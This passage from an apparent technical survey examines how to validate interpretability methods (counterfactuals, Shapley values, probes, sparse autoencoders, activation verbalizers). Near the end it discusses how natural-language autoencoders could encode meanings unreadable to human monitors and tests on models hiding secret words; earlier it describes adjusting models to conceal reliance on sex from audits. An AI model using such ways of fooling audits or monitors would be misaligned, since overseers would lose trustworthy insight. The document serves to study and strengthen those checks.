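A more basic problem is that a classifier's predictions don't determine its energy. The probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. But if that amount varies from input to input, it changes the energy and therefore the samples. Two networks that make identical predictions everywhere can have quite different "learned" distributions, and training only to classify does little to determine which one a network ends up with. The formula is also the exponential tilt of a flat prior over pixels with a guidance strength of 1, and both the prior and the strength are choices. Altmeyer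 and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the sensitivity to scale and settings that is common in energy-based modelling.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the model instead. It generates counterfactuals during training and trains the model on them, so that explanations faithful to the model are also plausible. This could help a developer, but an auditor usually has to explain a finished model.

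### Does faithfulness require realism?

A realistic image can still exploit a quirk of one network. To test for this, Bender and colleagues trained a copy of the classifier from different random starting weights and checked whether a counterfactual also changed the copy's prediction. In one experiment, they planted a shortcut by adding a mark like a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it correlated with smiling. DiME, which keeps images realistic with a diffusion model, flipped the classifier's prediction on 88.5% of the photographs, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the copy. Their own method, which also uses a diffusion model but follows a smoothed version of the classifier, flipped 94%, and all of those flips carried over.

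Realism did help, though, because when the diffusion model was removed from the method on the images of squares, the share of flips that carried over fell from 96% to 41%. This supports using a generator, provided the copy is a fair test. A flip that fails on the copy may still be a fact about the original network, which is the one people will use.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires a faithful counterfactual to lie on the data manifold, to have neighbours there that also belong to the new class, and to change the input in a direction that goes straight across the decision boundary. Under this definition, an unrealistic image can't be faithful even if it exposes a real fault in the model.

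Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They object that using a generator explains one black box with another, and in their view an audit doesn't need clinically realistic images. If a small change that looks nothing like disease makes a classifier report disease, the audit should reveal it. Their method finds a similar scan that the classifier calls diseased and identifies the pixels that are enough for that decision. It then shifts a patch of the healthy scan towards those pixel values until the decision flips. This removes the generator, but the choice of similar scan, the shape of the patch and an optional smoothing step still affect the resulting image.

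Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) take a compromise approach in *Looking in the Mirror*. They first calculate where the counterfactual should lie among the classifier's own activations by reflecting the original across the decision boundary. A trained decoder then turns that point into an image. The classifier determines the point, but the image also depends on the decoder, whose training rewards realism. When they simply trained the decoder to produce images close to the original, it learned to add invisible noise that flipped the classifier's decision.

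### The same dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values divide a prediction among the input's features. The method adds features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction, averaged over all possible orders. The model can't run on a partial input, so the method has to fill in values for the features it hasn't added yet.

The off-manifold version fills in the unknown values from randomly chosen data points, which can create combinations that never occur. The on-manifold version uses only values that occur together with the known ones. The table shows results for the skin clinic classifier that only checks for a ruler, given a photograph of a large mole with a ruler. Each number is the classifier's average output, where 1 means malignant.

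| Known features | Off-manifold | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Size | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ruler | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When the method can use unrealistic inputs, it assigns 0.5 to the ruler and 0 to mole size. It assigns 0.25 to each when confined to realistic inputs, because a large mole always comes with a ruler. It would then also assign 0.25 to each for the classifier that only measures the mole.

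Frye and colleagues prove a similar result for the general case. As a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its on-manifold values approach a measure of how well each feature predicts the label in the data. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training 1,024 models, one for every subset of ten features. The accuracy each feature added across these models closely matched the on-manifold values of a single fixed model.

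They count this as a strength and have good arguments. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to hide its dependence on sex. The original and adjusted models agreed on 98.5% of the data, but the off-manifold value for sex fell to zero. The on-manifold values stayed similar because other features still carried information about sex. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the same trick with models that rely entirely on an attribute such as race.

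Off-manifold values can also mislead when nobody is hiding anything. In another experiment by Frye and colleagues, 20 features normally agreed, but in outliers the first five contradicted the rest. The model detected every outlier, yet the off-manifold values failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was more. The calculation mixes data points, which breaks the normal agreement and creates new outliers. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives a simpler example. If a classifier tends to label any image with many random black pixels a dog, blacking out pixels will distort the explanation for an image of a real dog.

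### Which inputs will the model meet?

Restricting explanations to realistic inputs is easiest to justify when a model will only receive inputs like its training data. Its response to a scrambled image then affects nobody, and training never constrained that response. But attackers choose their own inputs, and models are often used in new settings, where errors that did not show up on the training data can matter.

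An input can also be realistic even if it is unlike the training data, though people tend to confuse the two. A photograph of a small mole next to a ruler is ordinary even if this clinic has none, and another clinic might put a ruler next to every mole. Bender and colleagues built a real dataset with the same kind of gap, in which all the malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. A generator trained only on such data might never separate the disease from the hospital. It seems better to train the generator on the range of inputs the model could receive in use, and to show the unconstrained counterfactual next to the realistic one.

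### Run two models through the same generator

Running a method on two models that are known to disagree tests whether it can show differences between models. The closest published test is in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023), which used the same diffusion model to generate counterfactuals for six trained classifiers and one with random weights. The random classifier assigned none of its own counterfactuals to the target class. But other classifiers assigned between 14% and 23% of those images to the target class, even though the random classifier had not learned what that class looks like.

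The information came from a third network. Ordinary classifiers give noisy gradients, so the method uses gradients from a classifier trained to resist adversarial noise, adjusted to lie within 30 degrees of the studied classifier's. Without these gradients, the figures fell to between 0% and 4%. They also affected the results for trained classifiers. When the method explained one called ConvNeXt, a second classifier recognized the target class in 54% of the images with the added gradients and 20% without them. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids an outside classifier by building one into the generator, but the explanations are then about that built-in classifier.

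For an audit, the most useful pair is the model under study and a version trained with a planted shortcut, because the researcher knows how they differ. The researcher should first confirm without the generator that the two models disagree. In a hypothetical case where the shortcut is a ruler, this could be done by pasting a ruler into photographs of benign moles. Both models then get the same photographs, target class, generator and random numbers, and the search stops at the same level of confidence. The researcher counts how often each model's counterfactuals add a ruler.

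| Generator's training photographs | Ruler classifier | Size classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own | 96% | 94% |
| Rulers equally common in both classes | 95% | 7% |

The ruler provides information about the classifier with the second generator but almost none with the first, so the first must have been obscuring the difference. The gap should be much larger than the variation between repeated runs on one model.

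It also helps to test each model on the other's counterfactuals. If the size classifier assigns nearly all the images made for the ruler classifier to the target class, those images probably contain every sign of that class, and the change in decision doesn't show which sign mattered. The researcher can then undo the changes one at a time, for instance by removing the ruler but keeping the larger mole, and check which reversal restores the original decision.

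## Checking concept probes and learned feature dictionaries

A probe's prior determines which patterns it can learn, and a sparse autoencoder's determines which kinds of concept can become a feature.

### What a probe's accuracy mixes together

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations, and the probe is right 97% of the time on new sentences. The activations may encode part of speech. But they also encode which word the model is processing, and a flexible probe can memorize that "table" is usually a noun. In that case, much of the grammatical information comes from the probe's training rather than from the model.

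To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Table" might be an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with such a control task, so the probe has to memorize the tags word by word. It can still do well on new sentences, because most words recur. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

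selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, and its greater capacity to memorize could easily explain the difference. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of the probes with hidden layers on this task.

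Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings. By accuracy, the second layer barely beats the untrained network. But its selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there has to rely more on grammar. This evidence is indirect, since a layer could also raise selectivity just by making words harder to identify.

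A control task has to preserve the shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will help a model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC is on average 0.284 higher than this control's, and with Qwen 2.5 7B the average gap is 0.263. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

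Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe's accuracy comes from the probe rather than the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74% on a control task with random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. It ranked worst by selectivity among the probes compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on a control task. If activations make words easy to identify, they will help almost any probe learn random tags.

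### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Accuracy doesn't show how large a probe had to be or how many examples it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count both by treating probing as a problem of sending data. Two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and wants to send them in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so better predictions mean fewer bits. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

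In the online code, the sender splits the labels into blocks. The first block has t₁ labels, each with K possible values, and goes without any prediction. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | its activations, earlier blocks)

A probe that learns slowly predicts the early blocks badly, which makes the code longer. The variational code instead charges for the weights directly:

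length = KL(β‖α) − average log₂ p(labels | activations, weights)

Here α is a prior over the probe's weights, β is the distribution over weights after training, and the average is over weights drawn from β. The first term is the penalty for moving the probe away from its prior.

On ELMo's word embeddings, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but encoding the random tags with the online code took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with probes of ten different sizes and shapes. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had a shorter code length in all ten cases.

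Code length still needs a baseline. On another set of part-of-speech data, the variational code was 483 kilobits long with the word embeddings, 209 with ELMo's first trained layer, and 273 with that layer when the weights above the same embeddings were random. The random layers therefore achieved about three quarters of the trained layer's saving over the embeddings, presumably because even random layers mix in information from neighbouring words.

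### Scoring the activations and the probe's prior together

Bayesian model evidence is the probability that a model assigns to the data before seeing any of it. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, apply it to the activations and the probe as a pair:

evidence = ∫ p(labels | f) p(f | activations, probe prior) df

where f is the probe's outputs for all the examples. The integral averages the likelihood over every probe the prior allows. If the probes are too simple, none of them fits the labels. If they are too flexible, the prior spreads its probability over so many possible labellings that the correct one gets little.

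A made-up case with four nouns and four verbs shows how this works. The activation for each word is a single symbol. For each symbol, the probe has one adjustable number, the probability that the word is a noun, and the prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r nouns among n words with the same symbol, the probability that the next one is a noun is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If all four nouns share a symbol, their joint probability is

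1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5

The four verbs also get 1/5, so the evidence is 1/25.

| Activations | Evidence | Code length |
|---|---|---|
| One symbol for nouns, another for verbs | 1/25 | 4.6 bits |
| A different symbol for every word | 1/256 | 8.0 bits |
| Two symbols, each with two nouns and two verbs | 1/900 | 9.8 bits |

A probe can fit all eight labels perfectly in the first two rows, but earlier words help predict later ones only in the first row. The code length is −log₂ of the evidence. It also equals the length of the probe's online code, in which the sender transmits one label at a time.

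Both depend on the probe's prior. If the prior allowed only "always a noun" or "always a verb" for each symbol, with even odds, the first row's evidence would rise to 1/4, or 2 bits, even though the activations are the same. In the third row, a probe that ignored the symbols would have evidence of 1/630, higher than the table's probe.

Immer and colleagues search over many priors, including linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers, and report the highest evidence for each set of activations. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat the outputs of trained models. The best probe for random vectors was always a linear one that predicted the most common label. For real activations, the best probe usually had a hidden layer on tasks about single words or pairs of words, so choosing a linear probe by default would have made some comparisons unfair.

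The result still depends on which priors the researcher searched. It is also a single number, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that such a number can't be used to distinguish between explanations of how a model came to make a task easy.

### The argument for using the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of holding a probe back. They take the goal to be the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the labels:

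I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label beforehand, and H(T|R) is what remains once the activations are known. A probe's average loss, −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right label, equals H(T|R) plus a KL divergence that measures the probe's errors. That divergence is never negative, so

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's average loss

Pimentel and colleagues argue that every probe gives a lower bound and a better probe gives a tighter one, so weakening a probe on purpose only makes the estimate worse. They also object that control tasks penalize memorizing words, which is part of knowing a language.

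But, as they acknowledge, if every sentence produces different activations, a perfect probe could work out the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same would hold for an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. We would therefore learn about the language from this measure, but nothing about the network.

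In practice, the result depends on the probe even when researchers use the strongest one they can find. For English, a word's part of speech starts with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The best probes reduced this to 0.23 bits using multilingual BERT and 0.39 bits using fastText, which ignores the rest of the sentence. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In the others, its estimated advantage was zero or negative. A negative advantage would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" more precisely.

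The right probe seems to depend on the claim. A researcher who wants to show that activations do not reveal a patient's name should use the strongest probe available, because an attacker would. For a claim that later layers can readily use a concept, it is better to show that a simple probe trained on few examples can read it.

### A map flexible enough to fit any algorithm

A probe shows that a label can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers therefore intervene on activations to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first checks whether two shapes match and stores the answer as a variable. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and uses an invertible function, the alignment map, to rewrite the activations in new coordinates. One group of coordinates is supposed to hold the variable. The researcher copies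 that group from the second run into the first, reverses the map and lets the network finish. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, the intervention counts as a success.

Most studies use only linear alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations in each layer can lead to every possible output. A flexible enough map can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and produce activations that lead to that answer.

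They tested this on a task in which a language model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With flexible maps, interventions succeeded 100% of the time on language models with random weights. As training progressed, a simpler map was enough for perfect success. The effect of training therefore appears in how complex the map has to be rather than in the success rate.

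Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but the restriction is itself a prior about how networks store concepts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this prior some support by reporting no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small networks trained to repeat symbols do something similar. This is a reasonable argument for trying linear maps first, but it is weaker evidence that nonlinear cases are rare, because most studies have looked only for linear ones.

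### How the encoder limits which concepts can become features

With a probe, the researcher chooses the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder builds its own list, so its prior also affects which concepts the reader learns about. An SAE has two parts. The encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix W, adds constants b and applies a rule g that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder adds up one direction for each feature that remains:

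z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constants

Training adjusts the numbers in both parts to minimize the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², often with an added penalty on the sum of the z values. There are usually many more features than dimensions in x, so many dictionaries could reconstruct the activations about equally well. The rule g helps determine which one the SAE learns.

*Projecting Assumptions* works out which activations can switch on a feature under three common rules.

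| Rule | What it keeps | Where a feature is active | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Positive scores | On one side of a flat boundary | Concepts that a flat boundary can't separate |
| JumpReLU | Scores above a learned threshold | On one side of a flat boundary | The same |
| TopK | The k largest scores | Within certain ranges of angle | Concepts that need different numbers of features |

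If a model stores temperature as a position along a straight line, a ReLU feature can pick out temperatures above 10 degrees but not the range between 10 and 20 degrees. TopK ranks features by score and keeps the same number for every input, whether the concept needs one or five. Doubling an activation doubles all the scores apart from their constant terms, so the ranking depends mostly on the activation's direction. *Projecting Assumptions* introduces SpaDE, a design that recovered some concepts the older designs missed.

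Combining features can pick out some concepts that a single feature can't. For example, the features "above 10" and "below 20" are both active only for mild temperatures. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a group of ReLU features that must all be active can pick out only a convex region, one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. No such group can pick out "extreme temperature", however many features it has, because the line from freezing to scorching passes through mild. The theorem describes what an SAE could represent, but a trained SAE may represent less.

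An SAE's design can also affect the angles between its features. Some SAEs use the same vector to detect a feature and to add it to the reconstruction. Suppose two such features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and both have strength 1. Each detector also picks up half of the other feature, so it outputs 1.5 instead of 1. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, show that in the simplest version of this design, training pushes features that are often active together towards right angles. Separate detection vectors or added constants allow the overlap to remain. Right angles between two features in a dictionary therefore don't show that the model keeps the two concepts separate.

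An ordinary SAE also encodes each activation separately, and its training error is summed over them. This builds in the prior that the features at one word are unrelated to those at the previous word, although a topic may last for pages. Costa and Tolooshams connect newer designs that account for such temporal structure, including one by Lubana and colleagues in 2026, to the general idea that an encoder should suit the data.

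### Concepts that lie on curves

The temperature example assumed a straight line, but real models often seem to use curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B form a loop, and those for ages, colours and temperatures also lie on curved shapes. When they moved activations from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the model appears to use the shape.

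An SAE can represent a loop in two ways. It can use a small group of features that span the plane containing the loop, with the same group active for every day. Or it can divide the loop among features that each cover a short stretch, which is possible because a flat boundary can separate part of a curve from the rest. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, with many redundant features and no single feature that represents the whole concept.

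The sparsity setting affected how the SAEs represented known shapes in artificial data. They represented whole shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, they broke the shapes into unrelated pieces, and with many more, each feature became less specific. Someone reading the dictionary one feature at a time might find "Tuesday" and "midweek" but miss the loop they belong to. Bhalla and colleagues suggest searching instead for groups of features whose activity is strongly related, including features that are rarely active together.

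### Dictionaries learned from random networks

If an SAE's features describe what a model has learned, a dictionary from an untrained model should look much worse. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a further control, they replaced a trained model's word embeddings with new random noise at every word.

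Two language models scored the features automatically. The first read passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of it. The second read passages with certain words marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. Scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially in the larger models, while the noise control scored close to chance. Several measures of reconstruction followed much the same pattern.

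These scores therefore can't show that a feature reflects learned computation. A description such as "active on the word *court*" may still be correct for a feature from a random network, because the network usually gives the same word similar activations each time. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activate each feature. The number stayed small for random networks but grew in later layers of trained models, a difference that the usual scores don't capture.

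The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that individual words, unlike concepts such as a knight fork, are already sparse and meaningful before any processing.

### Random dictionaries for trained networks

A complementary test keeps the trained model and randomizes part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first built artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which spreads its limit on active features over a batch instead of applying it to each example, recovered 3 of the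 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

The data were the same for both designs, so the difference came from their assumptions. TopK's rule happened to suit the artificial data well. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real models, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance.

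The researchers then trained three restricted versions of SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B. One kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. In the third, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. The table gives variance figures for JumpReLU SAEs and editing scores for BatchTopK SAEs. The editing test swaps features to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan while still associating Paris with the French language.

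| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder can move slightly | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In the version that comes close to full training, the features could have learned a good deal despite starting out random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions, whose features could not learn in this way, did clearly worse on both measures.

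The frozen versions did better on another test, which picks the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. At one sparsity level, the version with a frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70, and the version with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has isolated a concept, unless the researcher compares it with the score of the best feature from a random dictionary of the same size.

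Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems right, because the experiments show that several scores can be high without good features, but they don't show that any particular feature from a trained SAE is wrong.

### Features that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, though this figure depends partly on the counting method. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. For SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the share was 42%. When they compared nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

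ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations were more stable than TopK ones. In earlier work on GPT-2, smaller ReLU dictionaries had over 90% of their features in common. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increased the overlap.

One interpretable feature found in only one of the two dictionaries responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

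Bhalla and colleagues reply that we should expect this kind of instability if concepts lie on curves. For example, three features spaced 120 degrees apart can cover a circle, and so can three others rotated by 60 degrees. The nearest features in the two sets have a similarity of only 0.5, so the rule above would count none of them as shared, even though both dictionaries represent the same circle. This explanation fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features stay within the same region from run to run. It probably doesn't account for every unshared feature, and a researcher who offers it should show that the two sets of features cover the same region.

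Agreement between dictionaries can also mislead. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, began from the same random seed. Features may therefore match between its dictionaries partly because the dictionaries had the same starting point.

### Keeping what recurs and testing it

The first check on a probe is to vary its capacity by training a linear version, one with about ten hidden units and one with about a thousand, each from several seeds. The results should include each probe's score on the real task, on a control task that matches the likely shortcut, and on the same network with random weights. The online code is a useful addition because it only requires training ordinary probes on growing amounts of data. If only the largest probe succeeds, we can conclude that the information is present, but not that the model has organized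 it in a simple way.

Checking a dictionary involves training SAEs with at least two encoder rules, and three seeds for each, on both the model and a copy with random weights. The similarity required for two features to count as a match should be set before looking at any features. The table shows invented results for such a comparison.

| Feature | JumpReLU | TopK | Random weights, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
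| Legal citations of any form | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| The word "court" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Polite refusals | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Approaching deadlines | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The feature for legal citations is the most likely to be something the model learned. The feature for "court" is just as stable, but it also appears in an untrained network. The feature for polite refusals appears under only one encoder rule, which may be well suited to finding that concept or may have created the feature. The deadline feature could be one piece of a larger shape, so the other dictionaries are worth checking for a group of features that covers the same region.

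Recurrence still doesn't show that the model uses a feature, so the last step is to intervene. An analyst can predict the effect in advance, for instance that removing the citation feature will make case numbers less likely but not affect other numbers. The analyst then removes the feature's contribution from the activations and compares the result with removing other features that are about as strong and as frequently active. If the intervention relies on a learned alignment map, the analyst also runs the same search on the network with random weights. If that network does equally well, the result comes from the map rather than from what the model learned.

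The model may still use a concept even if removing its feature has no effect, as in the toy network with two copies of its input. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its title that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs it. Training a new probe on the altered activations shows whether the concept is still readable. The old probe would miss any remaining copy if it read only the removed direction.

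## Checking descriptions of activations written by language models

People have to put the results of probes and dictionaries into words themselves. A verbalizer is a language model that writes the description for them, so its output is the easiest to read. That output may also be the hardest to judge, because a verbalizer can write a fluent, plausible paragraph even when the activation gives it almost no information.

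### How an activation becomes a text

Patchscopes involves no training. The researcher runs the model under study on a text, copies the activation at one word and pastes it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is". Another model, often a copy of the first, then continues that prompt.

Other methods train the verbalizer to answer questions. The LatentQA dataset pairs activations with questions whose answers the researchers know from the conversation that produced the activations. Activation oracles learn from a wider mix of tasks. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes yes/no questions, such as whether a text is positive, and a task of predicting the text just before or after the activation.

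A natural language autoencoder works without a question. Its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study and receives the activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt, which asks for four or five snippets of description. The reconstructor is a second copy, cut off at the layer that produced the activation, and it has to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

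‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the text and ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with smaller errors more likely. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a closely related method, developed independently.

This objective does not require readable text. In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though reconstruction improved. They therefore use a warm start, in which they train both models on the summaries where Claude guesses what a model is representing. They admit that their prompt for these summaries "leads the witness". The reconstructions explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the warm start, and 60% to 80% after full training. The fully trained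 model's descriptions still have the short paragraphs and bold headings of Claude's summaries.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a KL penalty limits how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move from those it had after the warm start. The warm-started verbalizer is therefore the prior, as the starting model is in other KL-penalized training.

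### Where the verbalizer's expectations enter

The wording of a question limits the answer. For example, "The name of the city is" presupposes a city, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. The verbalizer also learns from its training examples what kinds of things to mention, and its weights contain what it learned about the world before it was given any activations.

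The warm-started verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder uses the activation even without the reconstruction reward, unlike an image generator, which ignores the unit when run without guidance. Turning off the reward therefore doesn't separate the method's prior from the model under study, so a null run has to replace the activation.

The reconstructor also adapts to the verbalizer. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every activation about dogs and "dog" for every activation about cats. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap, and the error would be the same as with the correct words. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this and concludes that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a person will learn from reading the text. Only the warm start and the KL penalty keep the words tied to their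 usual meanings. Weakening the prior as far as possible might make sense for an image, but here it would remove the reason to expect English.

### How well the text alone does

A basic check is whether the verbalizer needs the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. The verbalizers received activations from a text that mentioned the country. The baseline, an ordinary copy of the same language model, received the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

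| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

For Llama, the trained verbalizer beat the baseline on two kinds of fact, athletes' sports and positions, and scored below it on others. The Patchscopes scores are generous, because the method produces one output per layer and is counted as correct if any of them contains the answer. With a single pair of layers, Patchscopes' average score for Llama was only about 0.1.

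Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The average was again 0.64. This doesn't prove that the verbalizer works the same way, but these tasks can't show that it does anything more.

Researchers call this shortcut text inversion. The verbalizer recovers the text around an activation and answers from that text, as any reader could. Activation oracles may be especially prone to it because, as *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out, they are trained mostly to predict nearby words.

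Another problem is that the verbalizer may answer from its own knowledge. To test for this, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the model under study on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted what the names suggested. A verbalizer that had never encountered these people named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. When they shuffled the attributes and trained a new model on them, the verbalizer's score fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was probably guessing from the names. When the names and attributes were pure fantasy, every method scored zero.

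A zero could also mean that the activations didn't contain the facts. The researchers therefore tried the reverse, teaching the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the model under study. The verbalizer was then right 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts, so teaching the facts to the model under study made no visible difference. Guessing probably accounts for part of both figures, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

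### Keeping the text the same

The clearest way to rule out text inversion is to use cases where the text is the same but the correct description differs. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) include such a test in their benchmark in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They take activations from identical words that follow different contexts and check whether the oracle's answers differ. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses models that each hide a different secret word. The user asks for a hint, but the researchers force every model to give the same neutral reply, so any trace of the word has to come from the activations.

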